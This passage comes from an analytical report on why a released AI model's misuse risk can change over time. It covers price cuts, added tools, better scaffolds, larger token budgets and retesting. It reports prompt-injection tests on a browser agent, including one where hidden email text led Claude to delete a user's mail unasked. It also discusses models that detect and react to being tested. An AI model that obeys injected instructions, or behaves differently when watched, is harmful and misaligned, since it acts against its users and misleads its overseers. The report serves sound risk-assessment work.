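One widely repeated figure is an even less direct measure of use because it tracks discussion. Choksi and colleagues collected data on 1.12 million models from May 2022 to December 2024 and found that activity on a model's discussion page lasted 43 days on average. It typically dropped sharply in the first 50 days and then stayed low. Only 8.5% of the models had any discussion. Hugging Face repeated the result in its spring 2026 report as a mean "engagement duration" of about six weeks, which a reader could easily mistake for the time people spend using a model. Many of the comments that Choksi and colleagues read came from users who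 could not get a model to run, and people whose copies work have little reason to post.

Hugging Face's raw download counts are the clearest sign that some models stay in use for years. The AI Wire gives the company's list of the 25 most downloaded models for January to August 2026, of which 13 date from 2022 and none from 2026. With a half-life of six months, a four-year-old model would be downloaded at 1/256 of its original rate after eight halvings. Automatic downloads inflate these counts, but they would have to account for almost all downloads for the half-life to be that short.

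However, that part of the evidence is mostly about small models. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads on the site to date, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Misuse of a small model like all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is of little concern, because it can't write a sentence. There is much less data on use after the second year for large models that could give somebody dangerous help. The continuing Llama downloads suggest that some use of capable models also persists, but the figures combine old and new versions and don't show how many copies people still run.

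### Models inside products

*State of Open Models in 2026*, an analyst article from theCUBE Research, argues that models stay in use longest when companies have built them into applications, automated processes and devices. This is plausible, since replacing a model in a working product means testing the product again. But the article gives no data on how long such models last, and it relies mainly on Hugging Face's download counts. Hugging Face warns that these counts leave out private deployments.

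Suppose a manufacturer downloads a small model from Hugging Face once and copies it into 100,000 cameras. The download count rises by one, and the cameras never need to contact Hugging Face. How long the model stays in use depends on how long the cameras last and whether the manufacturer updates their software. A manufacturer that sends out updates can replace the model in its own cameras. The model's developer cannot, and may not know that the cameras exist.

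Criminals could pack a small model into malicious software, so that the software works without sending requests to a provider that might notice and block them. The model would stay on an infected machine until somebody removed the software. Download counts don't measure how often this happens, or how models are used in ordinary products. If a manufacturer goes out of business, or its devices never connect to a network, the model inside them runs until the hardware fails.

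## How can the risk change when the model does not?

A downloaded model may run for ten years with the same weights, but the harm people do with it can rise or fall, because the number of attempts, their success rate and the damage from each success all depend on conditions outside the model.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, lists the assumptions people make when they estimate such risks: how often attackers try, how much skill each step of an attack takes, how well defences work and how much a model's abilities help in practice. People usually set these figures when they first build the estimate, and the participants warned that the figures may stop being true as the world changes.

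### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose people make 200 attempts to misuse a model in the year after its release, and 2% succeed. That is 200 × 0.02 = 4 harmful events. Two years later, people make 400 attempts a year and 5% succeed, which is 400 × 0.05 = 20. The model's weights are the same, but there are five times as many harmful events a year.

Doubling the number of attempts alone would have led to 8 events, and the higher success rate alone would have led to 10. If the developer had judged up to 12 events a year acceptable, either change by itself would have stayed within that limit, but the two together exceeded it.

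Repeating the original test would not reveal the problem, because the testers' own attempts would still succeed 2% of the time.

The figure can also fall. If defenders learned to stop three quarters of the successful attempts before damage occurred, the 20 events would become 5. All these totals measure absolute risk, so they include harm that the same people could have done with another model.

### Changes the developer makes

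Developers often cut a model's price after release. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, one of its reasoning models, by 80%, from $40 to $8 per million tokens of output "for the very same model" (Willison, 2025). Some customers suspected that OpenAI had swapped in a compressed version, but Ted Sanders, a research manager at the company, denied it: "Weights are the same" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

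$100 could now buy 12.5 million tokens of output instead of 2.5 million. An attacker could use the extra tokens to attack more targets, or to try harder at one. If tries are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with 100 tries and about 39% with 500. This assumes that the attacker can tell which try worked and that nobody blocks the account first.

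A model's price can fall soon after release. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026, three weeks after introducing it, and credited more efficient serving. An estimate of misuse based on Luna's launch price would have been out of date within a month. Lower prices make more attempts at misuse affordable, but they are not evidence that anyone made them.

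Developers also give existing models new ways to act. A chat model can only write text for its user to read. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a trial, which Anthropic began in August 2025, of an extension that let Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in 1,000 customers' browsers. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. In Anthropic's tests of 123 such attacks across 29 scenarios, 23.6% succeeded without its safety measures and 11.2% succeeded with them.

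In one test, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking for confirmation. The same model without access to the mailbox might also have been fooled, but it could have done nothing worse than write a misleading answer.

The developer can also reduce the risk of an unchanged model. Anthropic already sold Claude Sonnet 4 before the extension existed. In November 2025, Anthropic tested the model with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts at each test environment. Attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against the model alone and 10.7% of the time with the safeguards from the start of the trial. Improved safeguards reduced the rate to 2.0% without any change to Sonnet 4 itself. They included better classifiers, which are programs that scan web content for hidden instructions before Claude acts on it.

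### Changes that deployers and users make

A deployer is anyone who builds a model into a product or connects it to their own systems. Anthropic itself put Claude in a browser, but deployers often connect models to other systems without asking the developer. OpenClaw, a free program that spread in early 2026, connects chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to a user's computer, where they can read messages, send emails and buy tickets. *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, warning that people could give the program more authority than they realize. He added that greater access makes such systems more useful, so users have a reason to keep granting it.

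MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, described how a security researcher found in January 2026 that users had mistakenly left hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to anyone on the internet. The researcher could use them to reach the login details of other applications the users had connected. Krebs on Security (2026) reported the same mistake two months later. The companies whose models OpenClaw used could see requests arriving, but not necessarily what the answers controlled.

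OpenClaw is an extreme case of an ordinary kind of change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a deployment may gain new tools or responsibilities after its evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. For example, a company that first lets a model draft replies to customers may later let it issue refunds.

Deployers can also find ways to improve the performance of an unchanged model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that a technique discovered after release may show that the developer released a model without sufficient safeguards. More thorough testing can't rule this out, because there is always another way to improve performance.

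OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025 found modest hacking ability. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, then put the model into its platform. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) claims that this doubled the performance of the company's agent. XBOW had a product to advertise, but it is well established that scaffolds, the software built around a model, affect performance. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the problems on one coding benchmark with one scaffold and 38.8% with another.

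New people also take up tasks that used to need specialists. CVE records are entries in a public catalogue of flaws found in published software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,326 different people or teams credited with finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. Those never credited before received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues think the most likely reason is that public and open-weight models have made this work possible for people without a track record.

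That is plausible but unproven, since few records name the tool used to find the flaw and fewer than half name a finder. These people were also reporting flaws so that somebody could fix them. But if an assessment assumed that only trained specialists would use a model to look for software flaws, it would need checking against these numbers.

Deployers are well placed to watch how people use their systems, but according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), fewer than half of organisations monitor their AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small firms, only 9% do.

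### Changes that attackers see first

Safeguards can weaken after release because many more people look for ways around them and share what they find. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates a deployment in which risk rises quickly once a widely applicable way around the safeguards appears, then levels off.

Anthropic has published results close to a controlled experiment on what happens when attacks improve but the model and its safeguards stay the same. In November 2025, its automated attacker succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards then available. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported a test of the same model and safeguards against stronger attacks, gathered from professional red-teamers (people paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses). This time, 16.7% of the attacks that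 reached the model succeeded, about twelve times the earlier rate.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic ran the later test with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before acting, and the earlier one without it. It also had to change the model that judged whether an attack had worked, because the one it used in November was no longer available, a problem that can make old tests harder to repeat exactly. But the new judging process produced fewer false alarms, which would tend to lower the measured rate, so the change of judge is unlikely to explain the rise.

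The 16.7% is harder to interpret for ordinary users, because professional red-teamers are probably better at prompt injection than most criminals, at least for a while. Real attackers do use it, though. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding by CrowdStrike, a security company, that attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025.

### Defences outside the model

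If a model can exploit a flaw in a web browser, that ability helps an attacker only against people whose browsers still have the flaw. Once they install the fix, the same model can do less damage. Defenders can also remove whole classes of flaw. Lbath and colleagues report that errors in handling memory fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, after a move to programming languages that prevent such errors.

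Defenders can also use AI models for this work. Three software companies that scanned their own code with language models shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* announced a programme to give approved defenders advanced tools before attackers use similar ones on a large scale.

But defences don't improve everywhere at once. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of CVE records for January to October rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. When outside programmes sent reports in bulk to software maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws. The volume of reports may not be the cause, because similarly low rates predate language models and the programmes differ in the quality of their reports. Either way, many known flaws remain open to attack.

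Even a finished fix may take a long time to reach users. *Aftershock* (2026) examined 17 flaws for which its researchers had built working attacks, all in Linux, the system at the core of Android. It counted 397 cases in which a device lacked a fix that already existed, or 188 when counting only from public disclosure. Most of the delay was in getting fixes from Google's shared Android code to its own Pixel phones. Meanwhile, attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw.

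The overall effect on risk is unclear. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from a private report to a fix had stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016, and the median time from a public record to a known attack had stayed at 2 to 5 days since 2022. Defenders may have handled many more findings without slowing down, or attackers may not yet use these models on a large scale, but the records don't show which.

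*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) covers harms in general, not only those involving software, and describes three ways to limit the damage from an AI ability that has already spread. Society can discourage or prevent the dangerous use, block the initial harm when someone tries, or reduce the effects afterwards. According to the paper, some of this will probably happen by default, but doing enough will require deliberate effort and considerable investment.

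Society can also become more exposed. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes people making themselves vulnerable by using AI in high-stakes settings and giving it critical permissions, though it focuses mainly on more advanced future systems.

### When the first test was wrong

Sometimes the risk has not changed, but the original estimate was wrong. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the same model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test format, such as multiple-choice questions or free writing. Nobody could predict the size of the gap from one format alone. If the 2% in the illustration above had been 5 points too low, the true rate would have been 7%, and there would have been 14 harmful events in the first year instead of 4.

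Another source of error is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it has detected a test, or badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. If people later discover that a model has evaluation awareness, they therefore have reason to doubt the old result, but the discovery doesn't by itself mean that the model is more dangerous than they thought.

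*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. The paper also tested probes on six models. A probe is a simple statistical tool that tries to tell test prompts from real ones using a model's internal activity. The best probe for each model scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models' internal activity therefore contained some information about whether a prompt came from a test, even when their answers didn't mention it.

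*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated evaluation awareness in 37 open models and argues that it takes several forms, so a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which form the researchers checked. Because a frozen model's weights stay the same, researchers can apply a 2026 method to a 2023 model and learn whether the model's original test results were sound. Outsiders can do this with any open-weight model they have a copy of, but they can't examine the internals of an API model unless its provider lets them.

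Better testing methods won't remove all uncertainty about a model's risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail, because its possible uses are too varied.

### Who is in a position to notice

The table sorts the changes by who is likely to learn of them first and by their usual effect.

| Change | Who can see it first | Usual effect on risk |
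|---|---|---|
| Lower price | Developer, or the company hosting an open-weight model | Up |
| New tools and permissions | Deployer, and the developer if it sells the tool | Up |
| Stronger safeguards | Developer | Down |
| Better elicitation | Whoever finds the technique, including attackers | Up |
| New users and purposes | Developer in part for API models, often nobody for open-weight models | Up or down |
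| New ways round safeguards | Attackers | Up |
| Patches and other outside defences | Nobody sees all of them | Down, but unevenly |
| Error found in the first test | Nobody, until someone tests again | Estimate moves up or down |

Developers can be sure of noticing only the changes they make themselves, which include the ones that lower the risk. A developer that updates its assessment using only what it already knows will therefore tend to underestimate the risk. Developers of open-weight models know even less about what has changed, because other companies set the price and users can remove the safeguards.

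### Did the system change, or the model?

A sceptic could accept all these examples and reply that they concern the system around the model, so the model's own assessment still stands. There are good arguments for part of this reply. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety without specifying where and how people will use a model. They give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into visiting harmful web pages. The email may look entirely normal, and the model that writes it never processes the page. The best defences are therefore outside the model, in email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses.

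Engineers in other fields take a similar view. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. But work on frontier AI usually considers a model apart from any specific application.

If OpenClaw users give Claude access to their mailboxes, Claude's weights stay the same, but developers rely on more than a model's weights when they judge its risk acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which one developer states that its tests account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. "Current" refers to the time of the test, so if the tools or scaffolding later improve, the judgement loses part of its basis.

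The sceptic's argument would also invalidate the original judgement it relies on, because a developer that assessed only the weights could not have concluded at release that the risk was acceptable.

The distinction between model and system is still useful for dividing up the work of reassessment. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it. Similarly, a company that connects a model to its payment system knows what permissions it granted the model and can check them better than the developer can. The developer of an API model can see misuse across all its customers, which no single customer can.

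Which parts of a risk assessment need redoing also depends on what changed. After a price cut, the developer may need only a new estimate of how many attempts people will make, and can keep its old measurements of how often the model gives harmful help. If someone publishes a better scaffold, those measurements are in doubt, and testers have to run the model again.

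## How much more can an old model do with newer tools and methods?

When testers rerun an old model with a better scaffold or a larger budget, its score sometimes barely changes and sometimes triples. The gain depends on the task, on how hard the first testers tried, and on the model, since newer models usually gain more from the same improvements. Most of the evidence concerns models less than about a year old, and very little covers models that have been in use for three years.

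### The compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) was an early attempt to put such gains on a single scale. It examined fourteen techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as giving it tools, changing the prompt or scaffold, picking the best of several answers, and fine-tuning it on better data. Their inventors had reported results on different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), so nobody could say whether a ten-point gain on a maths test was a bigger improvement than a ten-point gain on a reading test.

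Davidson and colleagues therefore converted the gains into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a score p, and a new technique raises the score to p*. They estimated C′, the compute that would have produced p* without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the improved model does as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute. A gain of 1 means that the technique had no effect.

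One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Training it took about 1.5 × 10²² operations. Training GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model without tools, took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, so the gain was above 20. On another set of questions, a similar comparison with a different large model gave a gain above 7. On translation the gain was 1, even though one of the tools was a translator.

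LATS is a scaffold that has a model try several possible steps, rate how promising each one looks and continue from the best. Unlike Toolformer, it leaves the model's weights unchanged. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so LATS improved GPT-3.5's score by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. However, GPT-3.5 with LATS needed about 80 times as much compute for each answer.

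Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The highest gain, above 3,900, came from training a model to follow instructions, and was on a measure that the training had directly targeted. The same training gave no gain on many other language tests. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, and researchers may have chosen benchmarks that favoured their own technique. A large gain can also mean that extra training does little for the task. The team first estimated that asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of about 9 on some maths tests, but data from another set of models gave much lower figures. They also suspected that gains do not multiply, so two techniques with gains of 5 each would together give a gain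 of less than 25.

They predicted that with only minor changes a model such as GPT-4 or Llama 2 might become "significantly more capable in certain areas". Later experiments support this for some tasks, but the largest of them report success rates and the length of task a model can complete, rather than the compute-equivalent gain. These measures are easier to connect to what somebody could do with the model.

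### Larger budgets and more attempts

The simplest thing to change is the token budget, the number of tokens a model may use on a task. Evaluators limit it to keep tests affordable, and a model that reaches the limit fails the task. Until late 2025 the limit seemed to matter little, because models usually got stuck well before reaching it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested whether this was still true. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that they gave models released before and during November 2025 much larger token budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests. AISI made such long runs possible with compaction, which replaces the older part of a model's record with a summary. Older and newer models both solved more hacking tasks with the larger budget, and the newer ones gained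 more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The price cut for o3 allowed a fivefold increase in tokens, or 2.3 doublings. This would add about 12 points to the success rate of an attacker who was already spending all they could afford. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

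AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At 80% reliability on hacking tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier it rose from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had used the 2.5-million limit to chart the growth of hacking ability, so the chart understated what the models could do with more tokens.

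A small token budget limits long tasks most. According to AISI, a model uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour's job, and billions on a week's work. One AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Outside hacking, a larger budget can bring almost no gain. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests in other fields. They used the same scaffold for every model and raised the budgets above the usual limits. The table gives the average gain across the six models.

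| Test | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced maths | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
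| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Individual models differ widely around these averages, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests are small, but testers already allow many tokens there. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those two tests by about 25%. An old assessment that stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed that gain, while one that allowed 10 million would have captured nearly all of it.

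McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit an answer, carry on working and submit another, up to 999 times in one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 25 points between the first submission and the best one when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not. Extra attempts may therefore help some kinds of misuse more than others. Somebody trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked, so they can leave the model to keep trying, but somebody who wants instructions for a dangerous substance may have no quick way to check an answer.

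Both figures count a model as correct if any of its answers was right, which is generous. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so the score overstates how well a person who took the last answer would have done.

### Two scores on one day

A better scaffold can raise a score without using more tokens. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games made by the organisation ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline.

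In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (another word for scaffold) and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses features OpenAI built for its own models. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long records.

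The headline scores came from different reasoning-effort settings. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

Both scores date from the same day, so the 37-point gap reflects the choice of harness rather than any change over time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people then compared it with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison, which mixes the effect of the harness with the difference between the models. With the standard harness, Astra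 scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

OpenAI had already shown a similar effect on Sol itself. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after two changes. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping moves, and Sol then needed a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

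OpenAI had an interest in raising its own model's score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve that reasoning, so a harness that discards it underestimates the model from the day of release. Restoring it corrects a fault in the first test. The same change would not help a model like GPT-4, which has no hidden reasoning to preserve.

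### METR's re-measurement

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, has done one of the larger reruns of older models. It estimates time horizons from software tasks, mostly at 50% reliability. For each model it fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that would take a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, because setting t = h gives P = 1/2. The number β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

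In January 2026, METR changed its tasks and the software that runs them, then estimated the time horizons of 14 older models again (METR, 2026). It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that would take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 289 minutes (uncertainty range 110 to 1,268) to 320 minutes (170 to 729), a change much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

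The estimates for other models changed more. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two GPT-4 versions from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each. GPT-4 had not become worse at programming. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

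In a post that March, METR (2026) explained that its program had mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow and pushed h up for strong models. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256, so its corrected value should lie between 256 and 320 minutes, a range that includes the original 289.

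Other choices that METR examined have equally large effects. When it counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the horizon from 12 hours to about 7.

A careless reader could take GPT-5's 55% rise as proof that people had found ways to get more out of it. To isolate the effect of a new method, testers have to keep the tasks and the statistics the same and change only the method. METR did this when it replaced its old evaluation software, Vivaria, with a program called Inspect. It ran the old tasks with both, and the horizons in minutes were:

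| Model | Vivaria (older) | Inspect (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 did better with the older software, Vivaria, by a statistically significant margin. METR's explanation is that these two models are somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and prompts, and that Vivaria's happened to suit them. The difference almost disappeared with the new tasks. The effect is small, but it means a retest with the newest software can underestimate an old model. Anyone who wants to know whether a model has become more capable in practice should run the original setup again alongside the new one.

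Evaluators can retest a model only while it is still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer public. It ran an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview on the new tasks, with the old software, before those models were deprecated.

### Further training

Users of an open-weight model can also train it further. The developer made this possible by publishing the weights, so the risk assessment before release has to allow for it.

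Further training can greatly improve a model's performance in a narrow field. In one example that Davidson and colleagues collected, researchers fine-tuned PaLM, a Google model, on carefully cleaned scientific papers. The fine-tuned version with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary PaLM with 540 billion on the hardest maths tests, a gain equivalent to increasing training compute more than 67-fold. The fine-tuning used about 10% of the original training compute, which is high for such techniques, and the gains on easier tests were much smaller.

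Another technique trains a small model on detailed explanations written by a stronger one. Orca, trained this way on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, for about 2.5% of its original training compute. The estimated gain of about 10 is uncertain because Orca and ChatGPT come from different families of models. The teacher must be stronger than the model it trains, so the method cannot improve the strongest model in existence. But a model that was the strongest at release will later have many possible teachers, and its developer could not have tested their effect on release day because they did not yet exist.

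OpenAI tried to find the worst case for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. These versions still did worse than o3, an API model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The version trained for biology may have been slightly more capable than other open-weight models.

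OpenAI's test of gpt-oss after further training is stronger evidence than a test of the published weights alone, because OpenAI probably had more skill and computing power than most people who would misuse the model. But the test covers only the training methods and data of mid-2025, and users who have kept a copy of gpt-oss can apply whatever people invent later.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should treat a measured capability as a lower bound and introduce protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. They thought a developer could use a smaller safety margin if it monitored how people used the model and responded. Developers of open-weight models don't have that option, so they have to rely entirely on the margin.

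### Why an old model may gain little

Several results suggest that extra help cannot make up for weaker weights. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest of the six models they tested, levelled off earlier on FrontierMath than most of the later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on The Last Ones, apparently because it could not do the harder steps at any budget they tried.

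They also looked at whether newer models score higher because they solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, solve them more consistently, or solve tasks that older models never managed. To rule out luck, they counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solved it. On all six sets of tasks they analysed, newer models had more tasks within reach, and on five of the six they solved those tasks more consistently. Reductions in token use were less regular. Because the gains didn't come mostly from using fewer tokens, the results suggest that an older model usually can't catch up by using more.

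A longer run helps only if the model can notice a mistake and recover from it. AISI says that many earlier models levelled off because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors and planned poorly over long tasks. Davidson and colleagues similarly noted in 2023 that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. Hacking tasks are a partial exception. All ten models that AISI tested on its shorter hacking tasks, including o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their ceiling is still unknown.

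A careful first test also leaves less capability to discover later than a single run with a generic scaffold and a low token limit. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens.

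The safety margin a model needs therefore depends on how thoroughly the developer tested it. Suppose a developer decides that a horizon of 8 hours on hacking tasks would be dangerous, and measures 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The model seems to be a factor of four below the danger level. But AISI's figures for frontier models rose from 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose to 50 million tokens. If this model improved as much, it would already have been past the danger level at release, without any new technique, and the developer would have found this by testing with 50 million tokens.

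The estimates are more reassuring for much older models. METR's re-measurement of GPT-4 is the closest thing to a test of a three-year-old model on recent tasks, and it gave a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR used its ordinary methods and did not search for better ones, but even a sevenfold gain, as large as the one AISI measured at the frontier, would leave GPT-4's time horizon under half an hour.

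These comparisons come from software, hacking and maths, where a model can check its own work by running a program. AISI thinks gains may be smaller where feedback is slow or unclear, but it has tested fewer tasks of that kind. New tools might have quite a different effect on dangerous uses that depend mainly on knowledge and advice, and a time horizon for programming tasks is a poor guide to those uses.

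## Does an old model still matter once stronger ones are available?

GPT-4 would be a poor choice for someone planning a cyberattack in 2026 because its time horizon is so short. The best argument against reassessing old models is that an attacker would use a stronger one instead. This is true of many old models, but only for some kinds of harm, and only if the stronger model is as easy to get and misuse as the old one.

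### The case for leaving old models alone

People who want to do harm will use the best tool they can get. Once a stronger model is available on the same terms, they have no reason to use the older one, so withdrawing it or adding safeguards to it would prevent almost no harm. Even if testers correctly found that the old model had become more useful to attackers, the finding would be unimportant.

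Reassessment also takes evaluators' time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU AI Act's voluntary code of practice that covers the most advanced models, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It names four risks that developers must always consider: attacks with biological and similar weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. At one evaluation per risk, a developer with ten old models would have to do 40 evaluations, which would take one team more than three years.

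Reusing old tests would save some of that time, but the team could use the rest to test new models, which are more likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing.

### Absolute and marginal risk

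The argument depends on the difference between absolute risk, which is all the harm people do with a model, and marginal risk, which is the harm they could not have done without it. In the invented example of a model whose misuse grew from 4 harmful events a year to 20, suppose that the same people would have succeeded 1% of the time in the first year with other tools. They would have caused 2 events anyway, so the model added 2. Its marginal risk two years later depends on how much the other tools have improved:

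| | First year | Two years later, other tools better | Two years later, other tools just as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Success with the model | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Success without it | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Absolute harm (events) | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Marginal harm (events) | 2 | 4 | 0 |

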